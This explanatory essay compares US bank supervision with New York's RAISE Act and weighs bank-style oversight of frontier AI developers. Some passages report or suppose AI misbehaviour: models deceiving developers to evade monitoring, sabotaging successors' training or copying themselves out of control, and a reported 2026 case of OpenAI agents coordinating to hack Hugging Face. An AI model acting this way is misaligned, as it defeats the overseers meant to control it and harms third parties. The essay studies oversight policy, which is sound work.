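# Can Financial Supervision Work for Frontier AI Developers?

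## How financial supervision works

Financial supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks, insurers and other financial firms by officials who can demand non-public information and use judgement about what to do with it. American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s and the federal government began in 1863, long before most modern banking rules existed. On 1 January 2027, New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), will extend supervision to large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. Whether bank supervision methods suit these companies depends on what the methods are and which features of banking produced them.

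Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees banks with a national charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. State agencies such as DFS also supervise state-chartered banks. Together with the separate federal agency for credit unions, the three federal agencies supervise more than 8,500 institutions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

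### Regulation, supervision and enforcement

Financial supervisors oversee firms individually and can address conduct that no rule forbids. Supervision differs from regulation, which sets general rules for every firm of a given type, and from enforcement, which is formal legal action against a firm or person for misconduct. For example, regulation requires every bank to keep a minimum amount of capital, the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank could meet that requirement but double its lending to office developers within a year while barely checking their finances. It may have broken no rule, but an examiner can still press it to tighten its checks.

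Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, reduces supervision to robust powers to gather information and the discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, review a new product before it goes on sale and require changes. Most of what they tell banks is not legally binding, as the Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*. Banks usually act on it anyway because they know what the agency could do next.

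Many industries have inspectors who check whether firms follow existing rules, such as workplace safety rules and building codes. Bank examiners do this too, and Tarullo treats that part of their job as an extension of enforcement. Their job is distinctive because they also judge whether lawful practices might still be dangerous.

### Why governments supervise banks

A bank's failure can cost far more than its shareholders lose. Lenders to the failed bank may fail in turn, and its rushed asset sales lower the value of similar assets at healthy banks. If enough banks weaken together, even creditworthy households and businesses cannot borrow, and a recession deepens. Shareholders do not bear those losses, so they have little reason to consider them when deciding how much risk to take. Depositors might otherwise restrain a reckless bank by withdrawing their money, but deposit insurance gives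 most of them no reason to do so. Economists call the resulting incentive to take excessive risk moral hazard.

Outsiders would struggle to spot the gambling in any case. A bank's accounts show investors what share of its assets is commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank vetted the borrowers or what the buildings would fetch today. Borrowers can keep up payments on badly made loans for years until a downturn exposes the problem. A bank can also move money into a new line of business much faster than a factory can retool, so the hidden risk may grow quickly.

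According to Tarullo, the deepest difficulty is measurement. Nobody can measure a bank's probability of failure the way an environmental agency measures emissions from a chimney, so no agency could enforce a rule that capped it at, say, 1%. Banking rules instead set minimum levels of capital and liquidity (cash plus whatever the bank can quickly turn into cash), which officials can measure. Both are proxies for risk, and a bank can meet the minimums while its risk of failure rises.

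Banks have used credit lines to run more risk than the drafters of capital rules assumed, while still complying with those rules. Under the first international capital rules, a bank's promise to lend for up to one year required no capital, while a longer promise carried a 50% weight in the calculation. Banks responded by making many promises that lasted just under a year. Regulators later imposed capital charges on all committed credit lines, and Tarullo reports hearing that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines with a private assurance that they will honour them. Those lines do not appear in banks' formal reports, so only someone with access to the inside of the bank would find them.

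He concludes from this that supervisors have a fairly modest job. The rules already reflect a trade-off between more lending now and a smaller chance of a crisis later, and supervisors should stop banks from undermining it, without quietly raising the requirements. Where no rule exists, supervisors have to make the trade-off themselves. They did so for most of banking in the 1960s, because binding capital rules arrived only in 1985. A supervisor of AI developers would start in much the same position, since AI law has no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio.

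### One supervisory cycle

The supervisory cycle starts with the quarterly "Call Report" that every insured bank files on its balance sheet and income. Agency staff check the figures for oddities such as unusually fast loan growth. Dedicated teams of supervisors also monitor the largest banks year-round and typically examine them several times a year. A small bank in good condition may see examiners only once every 18 months.

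An examination is a structured inspection of a firm's records, systems and staff. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes it as an evaluation of a bank's activities, risk management and financial condition, with extra targeted examinations where supervisors know of or suspect a risk. Examiners ask for documents, test samples of loan files and question the people responsible. They close with an exit meeting and a written report. Sometimes they conduct a horizontal review, examining the same issue at several banks at once so they can compare them. The Federal Reserve cut back on these reviews in 2026 and stopped criticising banks merely for falling short of the best practice among their peers.

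After an examination, supervisors give the bank a confidential rating. American agencies use a system called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 and then give the bank a composite score on the same scale. The agencies created the system in 1979 and added the sixth component in 1996. A bank with a poor score pays more for deposit insurance and may need approval to change its directors or senior managers, and regulators can block its mergers. The threat of a blocked merger works especially well because mergers are urgent, so banks fix old problems quickly to get one approved.

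The weight given to the management score remains disputed. In a proposal published in the Federal Register (2026) in May, the agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. Banks had complained about this influence. The proposal dropped an instruction to give management "special consideration" and generally reserved bad management scores for weaknesses that create material financial risk. The agencies' joint council, the FFIEC (2026), announced the final revisions on 4 December. OCC examiners will keep using the older version until the OCC adopts the changes, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

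Ratings can also change because the definitions change. The Federal Reserve has a separate rating system for large institutions, and in January 2026 it loosened the definition of "well managed". The share of large institutions that qualified rose within the month, which could have happened without any change in their risk management. According to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, the new definition made more banks eligible to expand.

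When examiners find a problem that a bank must correct, they issue a supervisory finding, a written and usually confidential notice to the bank's management and board. US agencies call the main kind a "matter requiring attention", and the Federal Reserve also has a more urgent version. At the end of 2025, the eight American banks classed as globally systemically important had 121 open findings from the Federal Reserve, or about 15 each. The 3,316 community banking organisations it supervises had 1,007, fewer than one for every three firms. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

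The bank then plans and carries out a repair, and someone has to confirm that it worked. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's heads of supervision, Guynn and Williams, told examiners in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) to rely on the bank's own internal auditors for this unless the auditors were ineffective or had not checked the repair. They also told examiners not to test whether a repair lasts. If it fails later, staff issue a new finding. (The current version of the statement (Federal Reserve, 2026) dates from 24 September.) The change was partly meant to reduce delays, but it makes the supervisor rely on employees of the bank it supervises. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), in *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026), found that for most of the horizontal-review findings it sampled at large banks, staff finished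 checking the repair several months after the bank had submitted its evidence.

When a bank does not fix a problem, or the problem is serious enough from the start, the supervisor escalates by lowering the bank's rating or opening an enforcement action. Many such actions end in a consent order, a published settlement in which the bank agrees to make the required corrections and pay any penalty, usually without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The agencies can also order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove an officer or end its deposit insurance, which for most banks amounts to closure.

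Supervisors need a stronger case for an enforcement action than for a finding. Under a rule the OCC and FDIC published in September (Federal Register 2026), a finding based on imprudence requires a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and "could reasonably be expected to" do material harm to the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. An enforcement action for an "unsafe or unsound practice" requires that such harm be *likely*. Harm that has already happened satisfies either test, and an actual breach of banking law can justify a finding by itself. Guynn and Williams set similar thresholds at the Federal Reserve, requiring a "significant probability of significant harm" for a finding and an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" for enforcement.

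These thresholds took effect at the OCC and FDIC on 2 November 2026, despite objections. Critics said that by the time harm is likely it may be too late to prevent, and that the test would keep supervisors from acting on rare but enormous risks. Others argued that sloppy policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated that link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience as supervisors. They may be right about banks, where losses on loans eventually show up in the accounts. The objection about rare risks is stronger for AI, because a catastrophe can be worth preventing even when it is far from likely. An AI supervisor that adopted the current bank test unchanged could seldom act in advance.

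### How the remedies grew

For most of their history, American supervisors had almost none of these intermediate steps. The 1863 law that set up federal supervision let the OCC close a national bank that broke a statutory requirement, such as the rule that banks back the notes they issued with government bonds. An examiner who saw reckless but lawful lending could demand a change. If the bank refused, the OCC had no legal recourse unless the bank had also broken the statute and the Comptroller was willing to close it. Closing a bank over a modest breach could leave its customers without their source of credit, so the OCC often let breaches pass. The FDIC, founded in the 1930s, had a similar problem because its main sanction was withdrawing deposit insurance.

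Congress filled the gap in stages. In 1966 it gave the agencies power to issue cease-and-desist orders against unsafe or unsound practices and to remove bank officials for certain kinds of misconduct, but it did not define "unsafe or unsound". Courts have often borrowed the description that John Horne, then head of the agency for savings institutions, gave Congress that year: conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation whose possible consequences, if it continued, would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage". The 2026 rule builds on Horne's description but is noticeably narrower, because his included *possible* consequences.

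In 1978 Congress added civil money penalties and widened regulators' power to remove bank officials. The penalties accrue daily, and the maximum depends on the offender's state of mind. The statute sets a maximum of $25,000 a day for recklessness that is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings the offender a gain. The maximum is higher for knowing misconduct that leads to a substantial loss or gain.

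After the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, Congress took away some of bank supervisors' discretion. As a bank's capital falls through set categories, its supervisor must take certain measures and may take others. This rule guards against supervisors who see trouble and hesitate to act, but it requires a numerical trigger.

### Who pays, and who may see the results

A levy is a charge on supervised firms that pays for their supervisor; New York law calls it an assessment. The OCC is funded by such charges instead of annual funding from Congress, and DFS also bills the firms it oversees. Levies spare taxpayers the cost and let a supervisor's budget grow with its industry. They can also make a supervisor reluctant to lose the firms that fund it, because American banks can switch between state and national charters, and a bank that switches pays its fees to a different agency. Banks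 pay separate deposit insurance premiums, which mainly cover the cost of bank failures.

Supervisors keep ratings, examination reports and most findings secret, and a bank may not publish its own rating. One reason is that news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank. Another is that bank staff speak more freely to examiners when their answers will not reach competitors or plaintiffs. In 2026, the OCC and FDIC both proposed new rules on the disclosure of bank information, and the ABA Banking Journal reported in August that the FDIC was extending its comment deadline.

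Secrecy makes supervisors hard to judge. The public usually learns how a bank was supervised only after it has failed, as with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate any failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, but as Tarullo notes, nearly all of those reports concern small banks. An AI developer has no depositors to panic, so the case for keeping its examinations confidential would have to rest on encouraging candour and protecting trade secrets and the security of its models.

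Six instruments of financial supervision could carry over to AI developers, at least on paper.

| Instrument | What happens | Form in US finance |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The firm identifies itself, its owners and its activities to the supervisor | Banks face a stricter version: they need a charter before they can open |
| Levy | The firm pays towards the cost of its own supervision | OCC and DFS assessments |
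| Incident report | The firm tells the supervisor promptly about a serious event | Banks have 36 hours to report a major computer-security incident |
| Examination | Officials inspect records, systems and staff, and the firm must answer their findings | Every 12 to 18 months at small banks, several times a year at the largest |
| Certification | The firm signs a statement that it complied with a rule | The yearly filing under Part 500, the DFS cybersecurity regulation |
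| Penalty | The firm pays for a violation or a dangerous practice | Daily civil money penalties, often as part of a consent order |

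## New York's AI law and its financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires the largest developers of frontier AI to register with the state, pay for their oversight, publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will administer it. Like a bank supervisor, DIGIT will keep a register, collect a levy and receive reports, but the Act does not give its staff the power to examine the companies.

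Legislators passed the first version of the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that they amend it. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the agreed changes were meant to bring it closer to California's law on frontier AI. The amending bill, S8828, replaced the 2025 text with a new article. Hochul signed that bill on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

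Many summaries still describe the 2025 text. The quickest way to check one is by its maximum fines, which are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. One summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, gives $10 million and $30 million. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* includes audits among developers' duties, and the law firm Jones Walker lists protections for employees who report dangers, but S8828 contains neither. The version covered in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) required a yearly independent audit and gave officials access to unredacted safety protocols.

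### What developers must do

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (S8828) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if its group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's duties apply only to large developers. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

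The law addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

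A large developer registers by filing a disclosure statement that gives its names and addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of at least 50%. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. None of the items the Act lists for the statement concerns safety, though DIGIT can ask for more information.

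Large developers also pay a levy, in "pro rata shares", that covers all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. The Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power, number of models or something else. Each basis would divide the costs differently, and the choice matters to every company above the threshold because there are so few of them.

The Act's core requirement is that each large developer write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which documents its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it manages risk from models that only its own staff use. The major developers were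 already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings. From January, a large developer that breaks its own framework will also be breaking the law.

The Act requires a developer to describe in detail how it handles each subject in its framework, but sets no standard for how good the framework has to be. A developer could therefore reduce its risk of breaking the framework by promising little. It can also loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The nearest equivalent in finance would be a bank that writes its own capital rule and can change it if it publicly explains why.

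A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can include this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

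Some of the most serious risks may come from models that the public never sees. Large developers must therefore send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts. This is the Act's closest equivalent to a bank's quarterly Call Report. Unless DIGIT prescribes a format, however, each developer will summarise its assessments in its own terms, and the summaries will be hard to compare.

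A developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

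The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and it covers loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights only if death or bodily injury results. Theft of the weights that injured nobody would not trigger the access clause. Only one category requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

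The Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. A statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation.

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a public annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, along with any changes to the law that it recommends. It can also write rules to implement the Act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency.

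### Who can punish a breach

New York split enforcement between DIGIT and the Attorney General. DIGIT can impose penalties itself, after notice and a hearing, for violations involving the disclosure statement or the levy. Almost all other enforcement requires the Attorney General to bring a civil action. The maximum fine in those cases is $1 million or $3 million, depending on the severity of the violation.

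| Duty | Who has it | Who can penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|
| File an accurate disclosure statement | Large developers | DIGIT, at $1,000 a day |
| Pay the levy | Large developers | DIGIT, for an amount equal to the unpaid levy |
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Large developers | Attorney General |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | Attorney General, against large developers only |
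| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Attorney General |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Attorney General, against large developers only |
| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Attorney General, against large developers only |

The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller developers have duties with no stated penalty. People who are harmed cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

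Another problem with the split is that DIGIT will receive the confidential reports, and so will probably notice problems first, but cannot sue over a broken framework or a late incident report. It has to consider passing such reports to the Attorney General, who decides whether to act. A bank supervisor can usually escalate a problem without asking another agency. A developer that gets an unwelcome question from DIGIT may reasonably conclude that DIGIT's own sanctions stop at $1,000 a day.

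### What New York did not copy from finance

The Act does not authorize DIGIT's staff to examine a developer by visiting it, interviewing its employees, testing its models or demanding its internal records. A developer must keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years, but the Act does not entitle DIGIT to see them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety team will test every model before the company uses it widely in-house. A bank examiner in that position would ask for the test records, pick a few and question the people who ran those tests. DIGIT would have only the developer's own summary and anything a whistleblower sent in.

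The law requires no annual certification, and no executive has to sign anything about compliance. The three named contacts only receive inquiries. The closest equivalent is the transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise the steps it took to follow its framework for the model being released. The developer can be fined if that summary is misleading. But the summary is required with each release rather than each year, it covers one model rather than the company's whole safety programme, and no individual is accountable for it.

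DIGIT also has no power to stop a release. A developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so officials could learn the results of its risk assessments at the same time as the public. One clause resembles a licensing requirement, because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its levy. However, the Act does not let DIGIT reject a statement because a model seems dangerous, and the stated sanction for operating without one is a financial penalty.

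DIGIT also cannot issue anything like a supervisory finding that a developer must answer. If it thought a developer was faithfully following a weak framework, it could raise the matter privately, mention it in the annual report or recommend a change in the law. The RAISE Act is therefore a disclosure law administered by a financial regulator, because DIGIT starts with a little of the information-gathering power that Wills considers essential to supervision and almost no discretion to act on what it learns.

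### Could DFS's existing powers fill the gaps?

The superintendent, who heads DFS, has broad powers under New York's Financial Services Law, but most of them probably do not apply to AI developers because the legislature tied them to finance. The law's *Declaration of policy* directs the superintendent to supervise firms that provide "financial products and services", and its *Definitions* section (2014) begins with products from firms regulated under the state's banking and insurance laws. Access to a general-purpose AI model does not obviously qualify as a financial product or service.

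The superintendent's specific powers have the same limit. *Regulations by superintendent* (2014) allows rules and orders "involving financial products and services". *Injunction to restrain violation of this chapter* lets the superintendent ask a court to halt breaches of the financial services, insurance or banking laws, but the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law. *Powers of the superintendent* (2014) also includes any powers conferred by "any other law of this state", which here means the short list in the RAISE Act.

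The subpoena is the best candidate. Under *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (2014), the superintendent can summon witnesses, question them under oath and require any documents the superintendent considers relevant to a "hearing or investigation". Refusing without just cause is a misdemeanour. The provision does not mention financial products. The RAISE Act provides for hearings over disclosure statements and unpaid levies, so DFS could plausibly use subpoenas in those hearings, though they would mostly concern ownership records and invoices.

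DFS's power to subpoena a developer's safety tests is much less clear. It could argue that "investigation" includes inquiries under any law it administers. A developer could answer that the superintendent may open only investigations that concern consumers of financial products, and that the legislature gave enforcement of the frameworks to the Attorney General. Even if DFS won, it could issue a subpoena only as part of a particular inquiry. That would help DIGIT reconstruct an incident, but it would not support routine visits like those in which bank examiners find problems that nobody has reported.

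DIGIT's power to write rules under the RAISE Act looks more promising. The Act gives an expressly open-ended list of what DIGIT might require, including information after an incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. DFS created its annual cybersecurity certification for financial firms by regulation, and DIGIT could try to create a similar filing for AI developers as an additional reporting requirement. The Attorney General could then arguably seek penalties from a large developer that did not file it. An examination power would be much harder to justify, because searching a company's records is different from receiving a report. A rule that let DIGIT block a release would be even harder to justify.

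### Preparations for January 2027

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET). According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit and was still hiring staff. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate potential harms from AI and help develop policy.

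In September, James had already urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can stay anonymous, the local outlet Fingerlakes1.com reported in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Tips could partly make up for the missing examinations, but they depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to take a risk, and S8828 does not include protection against retaliation.

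The rules will determine how much further DIGIT can go. EconoTimes described the portal and the deadline but no draft rules. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul has suggested the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The Act's examples of new requirements all concern information, so a mandatory kill switch would probably need new legislation.

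New York is also building some research capacity outside DFS. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the centre's researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results. This research could help DIGIT judge what developers submit, though studying models is different from inspecting the companies that build them.

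### Other states and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for much of New York's final text. The two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They differ mainly in reporting deadlines and administration. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both set a 24-hour limit when danger is imminent. California's reports go to the governor's emergency services office. New York adds the disclosure statement and the levy, and its law is administered by an agency whose regular work is supervising companies. Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026),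 so the same companies will soon be subject to laws in at least three states.

Those states could pool what they learn. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He first describes the risks from models that developers run internally, which are often more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, coordinated to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

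The RAISE Act supports the legal half of this proposal. DIGIT may share incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government bodies after weighing factors such as the severity of the incident and the risk to trade secrets. California could then learn of an incident well before its own 15-day deadline, and states with no such law would learn of incidents they might otherwise miss. The weak point is confidentiality, because the Act exempts shared reports from New York's freedom of information law but cannot exempt them from another state's. A secure platform would keep out hackers, but it would not block a valid public-records request in the state that receives a report, so New York would need assurances from each recipient before sharing. Developers who doubted those assurances would have good reason to reveal as little in their summaries as the law allows.

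Federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, could remove much of this. A week before Hochul signed the first version, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The order does not itself preempt any state law. *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge would need further federal agency action or a court case, and advises companies to assume that the New York and California requirements still apply.

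An act of Congress would be a more serious threat, and how much of the RAISE Act survived would depend on its wording. A narrow federal law on incident reports might be easily compatible with the Act, because DIGIT can accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of New York's own. Developers that chose to follow the federal standard would send DIGIT a copy of each report when they sent it to federal authorities. But a federal law that barred states from regulating frontier developers at all could end New York's regulation of them before DIGIT published its first annual report. If a court struck down only a single provision, such as the levy, the rest of the Act would stay in force.

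## The case for supervising AI developers like banks

New York's law falls well short of bank supervision. Some researchers argue that governments should supervise AI developers as fully as they do banks, giving officials the access that bank examiners have and the power to act on what they find. Peter Wills makes the central argument, and others have since built on it.

### Why discretion might suit AI

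Wills argues that developers understand their models far better than any government does, that the technology changes quickly, and that many of the worst risks are still speculative. A legislature that writes detailed rules under these conditions may restrict something harmless, miss the real danger, and then need another bill to correct the mistake. Supervisors can start by watching how developers test and use their models. When they see a problem, even one that no legislator foresaw, they can ask for a change.

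Wills thinks supervision could also burden developers less than fixed rules would. The government can postpone rigid requirements while its staff gain expertise, then tighten oversight quickly if serious risks appear. Developers would have a reason to cooperate, since those that are open with their supervisor can expect lighter treatment.

He does not recommend supervision for every industry, because supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little oversight of their own. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using it: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three.

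Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, support part of this case. They argue that AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, much as financial and insurance law focuses on firms whose risky products change fast. A rule about one model stops being useful when the developer replaces that model, but the company and its habits last longer.

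### A ban with a way out

Wills would have the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. This is much like a bank charter, which nobody may run a bank without and which requires the bank to accept examiners. Because developers would have to give the supervisor access in order to do the work, the supervisor would avoid the legal argument that DFS would face if it tried to subpoena a developer's safety tests.

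The supervisor would begin by collecting regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. Its staff could ask for more information if something looked worrying, and could sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model, undo a deployment or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. Wills also sees a use for delaying sound models, because safety-critical institutions may need time to adapt to a new capability before everyone has it.

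New York already requires large developers to register and pay the levy before they operate there. Wills would add examiners and remedies to a similar requirement.

The computing-power threshold that determines which companies are supervised is itself a fixed rule, even though supervision was meant to avoid rules that go out of date. If developers learn to produce dangerous capabilities with less computing power, the company that most needs supervision could fall below the threshold. The legislature could let the supervisor move the threshold, but then the supervisor would be choosing whom it supervises. The power to undo a deployment works when a company runs the model on its own servers, but not after it has published the weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

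### Dedicated continuous supervision

Michael Bennett, in an essay that builds on Wills's work, argues for the most intensive form of bank-style oversight, which he calls dedicated continuous supervision. "Continuous" means that supervisors receive a steady flow of information through frequent reports, automated data feeds, regular meetings and unscheduled questions, and also conduct deeper examinations. "Dedicated" means that each company has its own team of supervisors, who get to know its systems and its people. In 2014, for example, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

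These teams do not have to work in the company's offices. The OCC tends to station examiners inside large banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI supervisors would need to be on site only for close work on a model's internals.

The supervisory team would usually check how a developer manages risk and leave model testing to the company. If an answer seemed inadequate, the supervisors could investigate further, for instance by trying to repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. They would need whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, such as logs of a model's outputs and the reasoning it writes out before answering. They would probably not need the training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive.

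Bennett says that only finance and nuclear power have supervision this intensive, and he argues that the reasons for it there also apply to AI. One reason is that companies can game reporting requirements, meeting them while ignoring their purpose, as banks did with their credit lines. The more predictable the requirement, the easier this is, and a supervisor who can ask for anything is much harder to prepare for. Bennett admits that he does not know what makes gaming a bigger problem in some industries than in others, or whether AI has those features, though the money at stake gives developers a motive.

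Another reason to supervise AI developers like banks is their complexity. A large bank is so opaque that keeping up with it takes several people working full time. AI developers are also large companies, and even they understand their own models poorly. Occasional inspections work when danger comes at predictable times, such as a product launch. But a bank can deteriorate quickly between examinations, and Bennett thinks AI is even less predictable.

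All this is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could do extreme harm. Bennett assumes that the risks from AI are at least about as large as those from finance and nuclear power. Readers who doubt this have little reason to accept the rest of his argument.

Bennett's argument that supervision is affordable is stronger. He counts three to six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, supervising the companies would take between 45 and 120 people. That is a small agency, but the estimate leaves out support staff, and everyone on the team would need skills that developers pay very well for. If frontier models became cheap enough for many companies to build, Bennett would divide developers into tiers, with lighter scrutiny for smaller ones.

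### Models that only the developer uses

The argument for continuous supervision is strongest for models the public cannot use. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but Bennett expects the most serious risks to arise earlier, when a company uses its most advanced models for its own AI research. Such a model could sabotage the training of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control, or someone could steal it. A test on release day would come too late to prevent this. Wills also wants supervisors to learn about new capabilities before the public does and to monitor how developers use their own AI tools.

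Events in 2026 support this concern. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of models. As Anthropic's chief executive, he can see this first-hand, but he also has a policy to promote. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in internal training and evaluations, so testing a finished product at release would not have caught them.

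The same incident shows how little access can achieve by itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An on-site supervisor might have missed it too, but could have demanded an audit earlier. New York's quarterly summaries would probably not have helped in the spring, because a developer cannot summarise a risk it has not recognised.

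### Supervision by contract

Some developers have voluntarily offered outsiders access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for his company. By November evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

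Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the comparison with banking is misleading. Bank examiners can back their findings with orders, but the evaluators Amodei proposes could only investigate and report. Hill argues that if a developer picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look like an internal compliance department, which the company could set up without government involvement. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting.

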